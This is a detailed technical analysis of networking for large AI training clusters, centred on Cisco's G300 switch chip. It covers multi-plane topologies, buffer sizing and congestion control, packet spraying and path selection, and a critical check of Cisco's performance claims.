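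*Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) estimates network costs for 65,536 NICs of 1.6 Tbps each, using 102.4 Tbps switches at an assumed $40,000 each. A three-layer network needs 5,120 switches and costs $10,323 per NIC, while eight two-layer planes need 3,072 switches and cost $5,075 per NIC. Optics account for most of the difference, and part of that depends on the assumed module prices. A 1.6 Tbps module is priced at $1,200 and a 200 Gbps module at $100, which is a third less per gigabit. If the 1.6 Tbps module cost the same per gigabit as the 200 Gbps one, the three-layer network would cost about $7,900 per NIC, and the eight planes would save 36 percent instead of about half.

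The eight-plane design in that estimate also uses more than two million optical modules, compared with fewer than 400,000 for the three-layer design. In practice, one fast module can carry the links of several planes, but each fiber still has to reach the right switch. Khashab and colleagues route the fibers with shuffle boxes, passive devices that re-sort the fibers in a bundle.

The harder requirement is on the NIC, which has to spread each transfer evenly over all planes, accept packets that arrive out of order, and detect when a plane is congested or down. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, had to work around NICs that could not do this. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with eight planes in which each of a server's eight GPUs connects to only one. With 64-port switches, each plane can hold 2,048 GPUs, so the design reaches 16,384 GPUs with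 768 switches. The paper puts the cost at $4,390 per endpoint, against $7,500 for a three-layer network. To send data to a GPU on another plane, a GPU has to go through a neighbor in the same server, which adds delay. This made no measurable difference in training on 2,048 GPUs, where a step took 19.93 seconds with planes and 19.95 seconds without.

### Delay, optics and failures

In a two-layer network, a packet passes through at most three switches: a leaf, a spine and another leaf. The maximum is five with three layers and seven with four. Araujo and colleagues measured 5.09 microseconds between two NICs on the same leaf and 6.54 microseconds across a spine, so the two extra switches and their cables added about 1.5 microseconds. Zhao and colleagues found an increase of 2 microseconds on Ethernet and 0.9 on InfiniBand.

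A third layer would probably add a similar delay for the most distant pairs. This hardly matters when GPUs exchange gigabytes, but it matters more when a model is answering users and its GPUs trade small batches of data many times per answer. Zhao and colleagues give 120 microseconds as the ideal time for one such transfer, so the extra layer would lengthen it by 1 or 2 percent. Cisco also points out that a switch with more ports puts more GPUs close together. At 200 Gbps, a G300 leaf directly connects 256 GPUs, twice as many as its predecessor, and traffic among them doesn't have to go through a spine.

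The saving in optics is larger, although published figures differ because counting methods differ. If every link is optical, with a module at each end, a two-layer network needs two links and four modules per GPU, while a three-layer network needs three links and six modules. Araujo and colleagues therefore say two layers need two-thirds of the optics that three layers do. All About Circuits reports Broadcom's figure, which is that three layers need 67 percent more optics than two. That matches a count of switch ports alone, which gives three per GPU for two layers and five for three. If copper connects the GPUs to the leaf switches, only the links between switches need optics, and a third layer doubles the number of those links.

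For 128,000 GPUs with one link each, removing the third layer of switches eliminates 256,000 optical modules, which cost money, draw power and can fail. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Launched for 1.6TbE Generation* notes that a new switch usually costs more than an older one, so buyers' savings come from needing fewer switches, modules and cables.

Fewer parts also means fewer breakdowns, but the failure of a larger switch disconnects more GPUs. If a G300 leaf in a single-plane network fails, up to 256 GPUs lose their connection, and any training job using one of them stops. Splitting the network into planes gives better protection. When Araujo and colleagues shut down a leaf in an eight-plane cluster, the affected connection lost about 100 of its 800 Gbps and kept running. Losing one link between a leaf and a spine reduces the capacity of a GPU's connection by 3 percent in a single-plane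 800 Gbps network, but by only 0.4 percent in the eight-plane design.

Whether a link failure disrupts a job depends on how quickly the NIC reacts. When Khashab and colleagues cut one of a server's links during a transfer, the connection crashed in a single-plane network. With four planes, Nvidia's NIC moved the traffic to the remaining three in under 3 milliseconds, whereas a software method took 1.08 seconds. Failures in production can be more disruptive. During a 50,000-GPU training job at OpenAI, a faulty optical module on a leaf repeatedly interrupted four links, and the whole job ran about 25 percent slower for a minute.

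Each NIC in that cluster still relied on a single optical module for its links to all four planes, so when that module failed, the GPU lost every plane at once and its connections broke.

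## How the packet buffer absorbs bursts

Packets can pile up in the G300's buffer even when the rest of the network has spare capacity. A queue grows for as long as packets for one port arrive faster than the port can send them. If the packets overlap only briefly, the queue clears by itself.

The extreme case is incast, in which many machines send to one receiver at once. *Optimize Real-World Throughput with Cisco Silicon One* (Iny, 2021) gives the example of a search engine, where one server splits a query among many others and they all answer at nearly the same moment. In AI training, incast can occur in all-to-all exchanges, where every GPU in a group sends different data to every other GPU. A ring exchange mostly avoids incast because each GPU receives from only one neighbor.

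Suppose 32 GPUs each send at 200 Gbps to a GPU behind a single 200 Gbps port. The switch takes in 6.4 Tbps for that port and sends out 0.2 Tbps, so the queue grows by 6.2 Tbps, or 0.775 megabytes per microsecond. If each sender has 1 megabyte to deliver, the port takes 1.28 milliseconds to send all 32 megabytes, regardless of the buffer's size. The size matters because running out of buffer space affects both the waiting packets and other traffic.

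### Dropped packets and spreading pauses

A switch with no free memory can drop new packets. Most AI clusters use RoCE, the Ethernet version of RDMA. In its classic form, one lost packet makes the sender repeat nearly everything it has in transit, as *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) explains. At 800 Gbps and a round trip of 16 microseconds, that is 1.6 megabytes, or about 1,070 packets of 1,500 bytes. Losses that are rare on any one machine are frequent across a large job, and *Reimagining RDMA Through the Lens of ML* (2025) describes how each can stall a whole training step.

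Operators therefore usually run RoCE with priority flow control (PFC), which stops packets before the memory overflows. When traffic from one input port has filled most of its allowance, the switch sends a pause message to the device at the other end of the cable. The device stops sending traffic of the affected priority class until the queue has drained.

The pause stops every flow in that class, including flows to idle receivers. If the upstream device is a switch, its memory begins to fill, and it pauses the devices behind it. One busy receiver can therefore slow machines several switches away that have never sent it anything. Engineers call a runaway case a PFC storm.

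PFC also divides capacity unfairly. *A Congestion-Aware RDMA Front-End for LST Advanced Camera Readout* (2026) describes the problem in a telescope camera, where hundreds of circuit boards send data to a few servers. Pauses even out the traffic between cables, regardless of how many flows each one carries. If one cable carries a single flow to a congested 200 Gbps port and another carries nine, the single flow can get 100 Gbps while the nine get about 11 Gbps each.

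With separate priority classes, a pause in one class doesn't stop traffic in the others. The DeepSeek paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says that current RoCE switches have too few priority queues to keep all-to-all and all-reduce traffic apart. Cisco's data sheet for the G300 lists "multiple output queues" per port but doesn't give a number. It also lists a PFC watchdog, which detects pause storms and breaks them up.

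### Warning the senders early

Explicit congestion notification (ECN) slows down the senders responsible for a queue before the switch has to pause traffic. When a queue passes a set length, the switch marks some of its packets by setting two bits in their headers. The receiver's NIC sends back a congestion notification packet for each marked flow, and the sender's NIC reduces that flow's rate. DCQCN is the most common set of rules for how far to cut the rate and how fast to raise it again.

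The warning takes time to have an effect. Iny puts the minimum round trip in a small data center at about 16 microseconds, with 500 meters of cable each way and three switches. In the example with 32 senders, each must fall from 200 to 6.25 Gbps before the queue stops growing. If every sender halves its rate once per round trip, that takes five cuts:

| Time (microseconds) | Rate per sender (Gbps) | Arriving in total (Tbps) | Added to the queue (MB) |
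|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 200 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| 16–32 | 100 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 32–48 | 50 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 48–64 | 25 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 64–80 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| from 80 | 6.25 | 0.2 | 0 |

The queue peaks at about 23 megabytes, and more than half of that arrives before the first rate cut takes effect. Real queues can grow larger, because a mark placed on a packet at the back of a long queue doesn't reach the receiver until the packets ahead of it have been sent. The G300's data sheet lists notification packets that the switch generates itself, which would avoid that wait.

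### How long 252 megabytes lasts

The G300 has 252 megabytes of packet memory on the chip, according to Cisco. At the full 102.4 Tbps, it can hold just under 20 microseconds of traffic. Memory on separate chips could be far larger, but Iny says it can no longer keep up with all the ports of a fast switch.

Any port on the G300 can use any free part of the memory. In the 32-sender example, an empty buffer would fill in about 325 microseconds, after each sender had delivered about 8 megabytes.

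Some chips divide the memory among groups of ports, which makes it easier to build because each part handles only a fraction of the traffic. In one design Iny compares, four groups of output ports each have their own pool, so a single port can never use more than a quarter of the total, and the buffer in the example fills in 81 microseconds. In another, the pools belong to groups of input ports, and the amount of memory an output port can use depends on where the senders connect. If all 32 senders are in one group, the port again gets a quarter, but if there are eight in each group, it can use all of the memory. An operator would find it hard to predict which of these will happen for a given job.

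Even a fully shared buffer needs rules, or one congested port could take all the memory and leave none for the others. Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Occamy*, describe the rule that most switch chips use, called Dynamic Threshold. No queue may grow longer than

T = α × (B − Q),

where B is the size of the buffer, Q is the total length of all queues and α is a number that the operator sets. The limit falls as the memory fills. If only one port is congested, its queue stops at α/(1+α) of the buffer, which is 89 percent for α = 8 and a third for α = 0.5, a typical setting in production. Cisco's data sheet says that the G300 uses dynamic thresholds but doesn't give the formula. If it follows the common rule, the incast example works out as follows:

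| Setting | Fully shared: memory for the port | Time to reach the limit | Four output pools: memory for the port | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 252 MB | 325 µs | 63 MB | 81 µs |
| α = 8 | 224 MB | 289 µs | 56 MB | 72 µs |
| α = 1 | 126 MB | 163 µs | 31.5 MB | 41 µs |
| α = 0.5 | 84 MB | 108 µs | 21 MB | 27 µs |

The senders that halved their rates needed 23 megabytes. The shared buffer can hold that at every setting, but the divided one falls slightly short at α = 0.5, so the switch would have to drop packets or pause the senders.

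The advantage shrinks when many ports are busy. If all 512 ports of 200 Gbps have queues of equal length, each gets at most 0.49 megabytes, again about 20 microseconds of traffic, and splitting the memory into four pools would make little difference.

### Longer cables need a larger reserve

The switch has to keep part of the memory free for packets that arrive after it sends a pause. The pause takes 1.25 microseconds to cross a 250-meter fiber cable. By then the cable is full of packets, which take another 1.25 microseconds to arrive. At 800 Gbps, or 100 kilobytes per microsecond, the switch needs 250 kilobytes of free memory per port, plus a little for the time the sending device takes to react.

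A spine switch with 128 such ports needs 32 megabytes, about an eighth of the G300's buffer. Cisco's white paper includes simulations with 250-meter cables between leaves and spines and 50-meter cables between leaves and NICs. In its 8,192-GPU cluster, each leaf has 64 links of 800 Gbps to the spines and 128 links of 400 Gbps to GPUs. By the same arithmetic, a leaf needs a reserve of about 19 megabytes. According to the paper, the buffer has the capacity for "extended-reach lossless flow control", which is reasonable for buildings on one campus. But at 2 kilometers, 128 ports would need 256 megabytes, slightly more than the whole buffer.

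Between cities, pauses are useless: on a 400 Gbps link with a round trip of 56 milliseconds, one would come about 2.8 gigabytes too late, according to *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*

### Two claims from Cisco

Cisco says the G300 can absorb bursts up to 2.5 times as large as "industry alternatives" can. Neither its launch post nor its white paper names those alternatives or describes a test.

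The published memory sizes of the main rivals don't support the claim. Sharma (2026), in *Industry First 1.6T Liquid Cooled Switch*, gives about 267 megabytes for an HPE Juniper switch built on Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and says that all its ports share one memory management unit. Arista's *7060XE7 Series Quick Look* also lists up to 267 megabytes, "fully-shared", for a series that uses the same Broadcom chip, as Arista's launch announcement confirms. That is 6 percent more than the G300 has, so the white paper's statement that Cisco has the industry's largest packet buffers also appears to be wrong.

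Nvidia's hardware manual gives two buffer sizes for the Spectrum-6, 256 megabytes per chip in the specification tables and 160 in the introduction. Even against the lower figure, the G300's buffer would be only 1.6 times as large. For the G300 to have a 2.5-fold advantage, a port on the Nvidia chip would have to be limited to about 100 megabytes. Cisco may have had in mind a chip with divided memory, an older generation or a particular threshold setting, and the words "up to" are consistent with any of these.

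Cisco also claims a 33 percent gain, but explains it differently in two documents. The launch post says that "the larger packet buffer" raised network throughput by 33 percent in simulations. The press release describes the gain as network utilization and credits Intelligent Collective Networking, Cisco's name for the buffer, path selection and telemetry together. The same sentence includes the claim of 28 percent faster jobs and gives "simulated non-optimized path selection" as the baseline. If that baseline applies to both figures, better path selection may account for much of the 33 percent.

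The white paper, published three weeks later, doesn't mention the 33 percent, and none of its six test scenarios varies the size of the buffer. Outsiders can't repeat the test without knowing the size of the smaller buffer and the traffic in the simulation. No network can carry more than 100 percent of its capacity, so to gain 33 percent, Cisco's baseline network must have been running at 75 percent or less. Khashab and colleagues measured 98 percent of the theoretical rate on a well-tuned 64-server Spectrum-X cluster, and a buyer with a network like that can't gain another 33 percent.

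### More memory or better control

Engineers disagree about how much a larger buffer helps compared with faster control of the senders. Those who favor more memory argue that most bursts end before any sender can react. Shan and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that most bursts last less than one round trip. They also say that buffers have shrunk by a factor of four relative to switch capacity over the past decade because chip area is limited.

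Cisco's rule of thumb for sizing a buffer is to multiply the switch's total capacity by the round-trip time. Iny used it to calculate that a 25.6 Tbps switch needs up to 100 megabytes for a round trip of 32 microseconds. A 102.4 Tbps switch would need about 410 megabytes for the same round trip. The G300 has enough for Iny's minimum of 16 microseconds but not for 32. Iny acknowledges that the rule describes a worst case, because it assumes that all traffic in the switch is heading for one port. An unsigned note on a copy of the post at the University of California, Santa Cruz, calls the discussion "overly simplistic" and objects that it makes the switch responsible for buffering that the end points could do.

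A large buffer can prevent packet losses but still leave GPUs waiting, because packets are delayed while they sit in the queue. A queue that filled all 252 megabytes would take 10 milliseconds to drain through a 200 Gbps port, while Khashab and colleagues say typical transfers in AI training finish in around a tenth of a millisecond.

Nvidia's design tries to keep queues short instead. The switches first spread packets over less busy paths, and their ECN threshold is set high enough that they mark packets only when spreading no longer helps. The NICs also send small probes to measure round-trip time and slow down when it rises, which lets them detect an overloaded receiver before pauses spread from it. Khashab and colleagues report no evidence of PFC storms in more than two years of operation on some of the largest AI clusters. Although they work for the company that sells the equipment,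 this record weakens the argument that pauses are too dangerous to use at scale.

They also explain why congestion control can't replace buffer memory. They say DCQCN and similar methods either slow traffic too much during a short burst and don't recover before the collective operation ends, or react too late and lose packets. Nvidia reserves buffer space in switches and NICs to give its own congestion control time to work.

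Other researchers get more out of the memory a chip already has. Shan and colleagues tested a Huawei switch with 2 megabytes of buffer, setting the thresholds so that an urgent burst should get half of it with or without other traffic. When less urgent packets had filled the memory first, the burst took up to eight times as long, because the old queues drained too slowly to make room. Their remedy, *Occamy*, lets the switch drop packets from queues that exceed their limit. On an Intel switch, this raised the largest burst it could take without loss by up to 57 percent, and they estimate that the extra circuits need less than 0.03 square millimeters. Because it drops packets, *Occamy* is a poor fit for RoCE networks that depend on losing none. *BShare* (2026) divides the memory according to how long packets wait instead of how many there are, and it shortened the slowest incast transfers in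 a simulation with 256 servers.

Another approach is to reduce the delay caused by lost packets enough that the network no longer needs pauses. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) simulated all-to-all traffic with a method that resends only the missing packets. At full load, the method cut average transfer time by up to 52 percent compared with PFC and DCQCN.

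Packet trimming, which the G300 supports, also speeds up recovery. But *Ordered Chaos* (2026) points out that many existing networks can't trim packets, and that trimming doesn't help with packets damaged on the cable, because the switch discards them before they reach a queue. For the same reason, a larger buffer wouldn't prevent their loss.

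## How the chip chooses a path for each packet

Many queues in an AI network form because too many packets take the same path while other paths are empty. In the 8,192-GPU cluster that Cisco simulated for its white paper, each leaf switch has 64 links to 32 spines, and a packet for another leaf can take any of those links. Only two links run from each spine to the destination leaf, so the first leaf's choice of link determines nearly the whole route. The G300 supports several ways of making that choice.

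### One path for each flow

The standard method is equal-cost multipath (ECMP). The switch reads five header fields: the addresses of the sender and receiver, the numbers that identify the programs at each end, and the protocol. It hashes these fields into a number that looks random, divides that number by the number of paths, and uses the remainder to select a path. All packets in a flow have the same values in these fields, so they take the same path and arrive in order.

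The hash does not account for load. Suppose four GPUs each send one 400 Gbps flow through a leaf with four 400 Gbps links to the spines. The links have exactly enough capacity, but only 24 of the 256 equally likely ways to assign the flows give each flow its own link.

| Flows on the busiest link | Assignments | Probability | Time until the slowest flow finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9% | normal |
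| 2 | 180 | 70% | 2 times normal |
| 3 | 48 | 19% | 3 times normal |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 4 times normal |

On average, the slowest flow takes 2.1 times as long as it should, and 1.3 of the four links carry no traffic. A collective operation can't finish until the slowest flow does.

Flows can also collide further along their paths. Techstrong TV's *Cisco AI Cluster Networking Operations DLB Demo with Paresh Gupta* (2025) shows two leaves each sending a flow through the same spine to a third leaf, which overloads the link from the spine to that leaf. Gupta, a Cisco engineer, says most networks tolerate this because their flows are mostly small and their links are seldom full. In AI training, a few very large flows run at full speed at the same time, so the traffic sent to one link can reach 105 percent of its capacity while another link runs at 60 percent.

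Operators can split each transfer over several connections so that the hash has more flows to distribute. Araujo and colleagues tested this with RoCE on 64 GPUs. In a ring all-reduce with large messages, a single connection generally achieved half the possible throughput. More connections helped, but going beyond eight added very little. In an all-to-all exchange, 16 connections per destination did slightly worse than one.

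A very large number of flows doesn't guarantee an even load. Addanki, Goyal and Marinos (2024), in *Challenging the Need for Packet Spraying in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, simulated 256 machines that each sent 16 kilobytes to every other machine, a total of 65,280 flows. ECMP still produced queues of more than 200 kilobytes between leaves and spines, and doubling the number of flows made little difference.

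### Moving a flow during its pauses

Flowlet switching lets a flow change paths when it pauses. For each flow, the switch records the current path and the time of the last packet. If the next packet comes after a long enough gap, the switch treats it as the start of a new group of packets, called a flowlet, and sends it over the least busy link.

The packets stay in order only if the gap is longer than the difference in delay between the old path and the new one. If 250 kilobytes are waiting on the old path, a 400 Gbps link needs 5 microseconds to send them, so the gap must be longer than that. A NIC at full speed sends a 1,500-byte packet every 30 nanoseconds, so it would have to pause for about 170 packets' worth of time, which a large GPU transfer may never do. Flowlet switching therefore behaves much like ECMP when the gap threshold is high, but packets can arrive out of order when it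 is low.

Gupta said the threshold needs tuning because the right value depends on the model and the job. The aim is to make each RDMA operation one flowlet, so that packets within an operation stay in order even if whole operations arrive out of order. In Gupta's measurements, this left the links nearly but not perfectly balanced, because flowlets differ in length.

### Choosing again for every packet

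Random packet spraying picks a new path for each packet, whatever flow it belongs to. The load becomes almost even over a long transfer. If a leaf sprays 6,400 packets over 64 links, each link gets 100, give or take 10.

The packets then arrive out of order, because some paths have longer queues than others. A classic RoCE NIC treats a gap in the sequence as a loss, so the sender resends packets that are still on their way. Newer NICs avoid this by using a memory address in each packet to write its contents straight to the right place in GPU memory, without sorting packets in a buffer first. According to Gupta, Cisco's switches and Nvidia's NICs negotiate this feature automatically, and Cisco leaves per-packet balancing off by default because performance falls if the NIC can't handle out-of-order packets.

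With congestion-aware spraying, the switch checks the load and congestion on its own outgoing links before sending each packet and uses the least congested one, instead of choosing at random. Gupta demonstrated this on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs in an all-to-all exchange. Bandwidth rose from about 35 gigabytes per second with ECMP to 50, and pause messages almost disappeared. However, Cisco ran this test, and ECMP is the weakest alternative. In Cisco's simulations of a network without faults, local congestion awareness saved only 46 microseconds out of about 2,800 compared with random spraying.

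None of these methods prevents incast. In the simulation by Addanki and colleagues, spraying kept the queues between leaves and spines close to zero, but the collective operation finished no sooner than with ECMP. The machines had all sent to the first receiver at once, then to the second, and so on. Queues therefore formed at the last link, where there is no choice of path. The paper recommends randomizing the order in which each machine sends its data.

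### Why a leaf's own queues are not enough

In a simple example, four spines connect leaf A to leaf B. Two 800 Gbps links connect each leaf to each spine, so every spine can carry 1,600 Gbps from A to B. One of the two links between spine 4 and leaf B breaks, so spine 4 can carry only 800 Gbps to B, and the four spines together can carry 5,600 Gbps. The GPUs on leaf A then send at exactly that rate for one millisecond, for a total of 700 megabytes.

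| | Capacity to leaf B | Equal shares | Delivered after | Weighted shares | Delivered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spines 1, 2 and 3, each | 1,600 Gbps | 175 MB | 1 ms | 200 MB | 1 ms |
| Spine 4 | 800 Gbps | 175 MB | 1.75 ms | 100 MB | 1 ms |

Leaf A sends these equal shares whether it sprays packets at random or based on its own queues. Both links from leaf A to spine 4 work normally, so leaf A's queues for them stay short while packets back up inside spine 4. Those queues begin to grow only when spine 4 runs short of memory and sends a pause, which also delays packets for other leaves. If both links from spine 4 to leaf B broke, leaf A would keep sending a quarter of the packets to spine 4, which couldn't deliver them, until leaf A's routing table changed.

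Mixed traffic can cause the same problem without any fault. Operators pin some flows to fixed paths, for example because the receiving NIC needs packets in order. In its white paper, Cisco also recommends fixed paths for long-distance links between data centers. Suppose all the links work, but a third leaf sends 800 Gbps of pinned traffic to B through spine 4. If spine 4 divides its capacity equally between pinned and sprayed packets, 800 Gbps remain for leaf A, and the numbers in the table apply again. Cisco (2026) simulated this case by letting pinned traffic fill half the capacity of 32 uplinks on each of 32 leaf switches, so that an eighth of the network's traffic was pinned.

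### How the G300 gets reports from other switches

Leaf A needs to send a smaller share of traffic through spine 4, but only for packets going to B. Cisco could do this before the G300. Gupta described a feature in which switches share a metric for each path through BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), the protocol they already use to exchange routes. The first leaf converts these metrics into weights and combines them with the congestion on its own links. Cisco developed the feature for a hyperscaler and could add it by reprogramming its existing chips.

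The G300 moves this exchange into hardware and also reports congestion. When a link fails or a queue grows, the chip that detects the problem sends a notice through what Cisco calls a "hardware-assisted fabric routing protocol". The leaf where packets enter the network then adjusts its choice of paths. In the example, spine 4 would report the broken link, and leaf A would cut spine 4's share of the packets for B from a quarter to a seventh.

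Cisco uses "local congestion awareness" for information about the leaf's own links, "fabric-level congestion awareness" for information about queues on other switches, and "topology awareness" for information about broken links elsewhere. In the simulations, the reports describe whole paths rather than individual flows, which keeps the amount of data manageable. With one value for each spine and destination, a leaf in the 8,192-GPU cluster would store about 2,000 values.

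Unlike local measurements, remote reports are already slightly out of date when they arrive, and many leaves receive them at about the same time. If those leaves all move their traffic to the same alternative path, they can create a new queue there. Cisco's data sheet and white paper don't explain how the G300 prevents this.

A network also needs compatible switches throughout, and Cisco doesn't name a public standard for the protocol. Araujo and colleagues object that commercial multipath systems from Broadcom and Cisco, in which the switches also put packets back in order, are proprietary and need the same kind of switch everywhere. The objection seems to apply to the G300's reports too. An operator who adds G300 switches to an older cluster may not get the full benefit until the old switches are replaced.

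### The measurements behind the choice

The leaf's choice of path depends on the measurements it receives. Nick Kucharewski of Cisco told Techzine that the load balancer can account for link errors and downstream bottlenecks, which requires detailed telemetry, the measurements a switch reports while it runs. The G300 has counters for port load, delays, large flows and microbursts, which are traffic peaks too short to show up in ordinary averages.

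Link errors can give early warning of a failing link. Ethernet's error correction can repair up to 15 wrong symbols in each block, so a deteriorating link may deliver perfect packets until it starts to lose them. In a blog post about its Intelligent Packet Flow features, Cisco lists a check that uses histograms of errors to find such links. The histogram probably groups blocks by how many symbols needed repair. On a healthy link, nearly all blocks would need few or no repairs. If a growing number needed 10 or 12, the switch could move traffic elsewhere before any packet was lost, which Cisco calls "gray-link-aware rerouting".

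Some of the chip's signals are for the NICs. One is congestion signaling (CSIG), in which a short tag in the packet shows how congested the path is. A switch can also notify a sender that a destination has become unreachable. When it trims a packet, it can return the header directly to the sender instead of through the receiver. Other data, such as copies of dropped packets, helps engineers look for faults afterward.

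### What "100,000 times faster" means

In the launch post, Cisco says the G300 reacts to congestion and faults 100,000 times faster than "software-based tuning". In the white paper, Cisco says the chip detects faults 100,000 times faster than "traditional mechanisms". Cisco doesn't give the two times behind the ratio in either document.

The American Bazaar, drawing on a Reuters interview with Martin Lund, reports that the chip reroutes data within microseconds. If that means 1 to 10 microseconds, the slower method takes roughly 0.1 to 1 second. That is plausible for software that has to detect a fault, calculate new routes and load them into the switches. The estimate may even be too low, since OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) says a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to recover.

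The speed matters in the broken-link example, where Spine 4 receives 600 Gbps more than it can pass on and its backlog grows by 75 kilobytes per microsecond. After 10 microseconds the backlog is 0.75 megabytes, which fits easily in the buffer. At that rate, it would fill the entire 252-megabyte buffer in 3.4 milliseconds, long before routing software could react.

But the number doesn't measure Cisco's lead over its strongest competition. Araujo and colleagues say that NICs using their method can bypass a failed path in a few tens of microseconds. A G300 that reacts within a few microseconds would be perhaps ten times faster.

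### Leaving the choice to the NIC

A NIC can choose paths even if the switches use plain ECMP. It puts a number called an entropy value into header fields that the switches hash, and changes the number to send a packet along a different path. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, whose steering members include Cisco, built its transport protocol on this idea. The protocol sprays packets across paths and places their data directly in memory, and the sender resends only missing packets.

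Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) applies many of the same techniques to RoCE. OpenAI developed it over two years with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. Cisco is not on OpenAI's list of partners. OpenAI published the specification in May 2026 through the Open Compute Project, an organization for sharing data center designs. AMD's *From Innovation to Deployment Ready* describes MRC as part of an open, programmable foundation for AI networks.

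With MRC, the sending NIC typically keeps 128 to 256 entropy values for each connection and uses a different one for each packet. What happens next depends on the feedback:

- If a switch has marked the packet for congestion, the receiver reports this and the sender avoids that path for a while. Switches don't mark packets on the last link to the receiver, so a mark always points to congestion on the way there.
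- If the packet disappears, the sender repeats it on another path and stops using the first one. It later sends probes to find out whether the path works again.
- If only a trimmed header arrives, the cause was congestion and not a broken link. The receiver asks for the packet again, and the sender can keep using the path.

*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) makes spraying mandatory but lets each NIC maker decide how to rotate the values. It also caps how far packets may run ahead of a missing one, which limits how many the NIC has to track.

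OpenAI and Microsoft went further and turned off dynamic routing in their switches. The NIC writes the path into the packet's destination address as a list of switches, a technique called SRv6. Each switch removes its own entry and looks up the next one in a static table. Araujo and colleagues had found that two adaptive systems interfered with each other. The NIC would avoid a broken path first, and then the switches would recalculate their routes and disrupt the balance the NIC had just reached.

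In the ring all-reduce on 64 GPUs, one MRC connection spread over 256 paths outperformed RoCE with 16 connections. With 0.1 percent of packets randomly dropped, MRC hardly slowed on large messages, while RoCE performed poorly. In a test with 42,000 GPUs, each NIC reached up to 92 gigabytes per second out of a possible 100. During a training job on 75,000 GPUs, a spine switch stopped forwarding packets and about 580,000 were lost. Throughput dipped, then recovered, and restarting the switch had no further effect.

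The comparison with RoCE is less useful for judging the G300. The RoCE network used ECMP, so the tests didn't compare MRC with switches that spray packets and avoid congestion. The MRC network also had four planes, while the RoCE network had one. The tests show that NICs can balance a very large network well, but not that they do it better than switches can.

Each approach has information that the other lacks. A NIC detects a broken path only by losing a packet on it, and every connection has to do this separately. The loss can be small: when the 75,000-GPU job started without a list of broken links, each connection lost fewer than five packets this way in the first minute. A switch can warn others before they lose any packets. But a leaf switch belongs to only one plane, so when the link to a GPU fails, only the NIC can move traffic to another plane. Nvidia's Spectrum-X uses both approaches,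 with NICs dividing traffic among planes and switches choosing the path within each one.

MRC also has weaknesses. It deliberately keeps the load on all planes equal, so one weak plane can slow down the whole connection. If the link between a NIC and a leaf loses many packets without failing completely, MRC can't reliably identify which end of the connection has the fault. To locate these faults, OpenAI relies on a separate program that tests every link in the network each millisecond.

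Cisco's white paper presents the adoption of MRC as proof that existing load balancing is inadequate and switches need to be smarter. It could equally show that large buyers prefer simple switches and smart NICs. Araujo and colleagues ran MRC over switches with Nvidia and Broadcom chips, and the switches needed only fixed routes, congestion marks and, ideally, packet trimming. The G300 supports SRv6, congestion marks and trimming, and Cisco says it provides the foundation for MRC. But a customer who runs MRC as OpenAI does would not use the G300's own path selection. MRC also turns off PFC, which removes one of the reasons for a large buffer. Cisco's features are therefore more useful to buyers who lack their own network software, or whose NICs can spray packets only with the switch's help.

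### Whether spraying is necessary

Addanki and colleagues questioned in 2024 whether AI networks need packet spraying. They argued that ECMP fails because it assigns flows to paths at random, and that a planned assignment could work nearly as well as spraying. Flows in one step of a collective operation have the same size and start at almost the same time, and communication software can split them if necessary.

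The Ethereal method gives each spine the same number of whole flows and splits only the remainder. If a machine has n equal flows for one leaf and there are s spines, each spine first gets the whole-number part of n/s, which leaves r flows. Ethereal then splits each leftover flow into s/g pieces, where g is the greatest common divisor of r and s, and gives every spine r/g of them. With six flows and four spines, each spine gets one whole flow and half of one of the two left over. Every spine then carries 1.5 flows, as with perfect spraying, but the NIC never has to handle packets from one flow arriving over different paths.

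This provably minimizes the load on the busiest link as well as spraying does, and the paper's first simulations gave nearly the same completion times. A newer paper, *OpenRDMA* (2026), also found a case where fixed paths were better. With 16-kilobyte messages, spraying one connection over four links raised its useful throughput from 92 to 324 Gbps. With 4-kilobyte messages, fixed paths reached 212 Gbps and spraying only 164. Each of those smaller messages needed one packet of 4,068 bytes and another of 28, so spreading the packets evenly across the links didn't spread the data evenly.

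Ethereal's proof assumes flows of equal size in a leaf-spine network where every link works, and the paper leaves link failures for later research. That is a serious gap in a large cluster. OpenAI has seen several links between leaves and spines fail briefly within a single minute of training. A flow assigned to a failed link would stop until it was moved to another, whereas a sprayed connection often loses just one packet.

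## Where the claim of 28 percent faster jobs comes from

Cisco's best-known claim about the G300 is that it cuts job completion time (JCT) by 28 percent. Most of that reduction depends on broken links. The figure comes from a simulated cluster in which two links are broken and the competing method never adjusts to the loss. When every link in the same cluster works and all traffic is sprayed, the G300's advantage is less than 1 percent.

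### Six simulated scenarios

In its white paper, Cisco simulated packets on two leaf-spine networks, the 8,192-GPU cluster and a larger one with 16,384 GPUs. Both give every GPU a 400 Gbps link, but the larger network has one 800 Gbps link between each leaf and each spine, while the smaller has two.

The GPUs work in groups of 16. Each group performs a ring all-reduce in which every GPU sends and receives 134.4 megabytes, which corresponds to a list of about 72 megabytes per GPU. Sending that much data at 400 Gbps takes 2,688 microseconds. Cisco's ideal collective completion time (CCT) is slightly longer, at 2,767 to 2,859 microseconds depending on the scenario. All 512 groups start within 4 microseconds of each other, and Cisco records the slowest group's time.

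| Scenario | Traffic | Broken links | G300, time above ideal | Random spraying, time above ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all sprayed | none | 2% | about 4% |
| 2 | all sprayed | 2 | 2.27% | about 89% |
| 3 | 12.5% pinned | none | 2.86% | about 48% |
| 4 | 12.5% pinned | 2 | 3.18% | about 91% |
| 5 | 12.5% pinned, long cables | 2 | 3.66% | at most 50% |
| 6 | 12.5% pinned, long cables | 16 | 4.54% | at most 50% |

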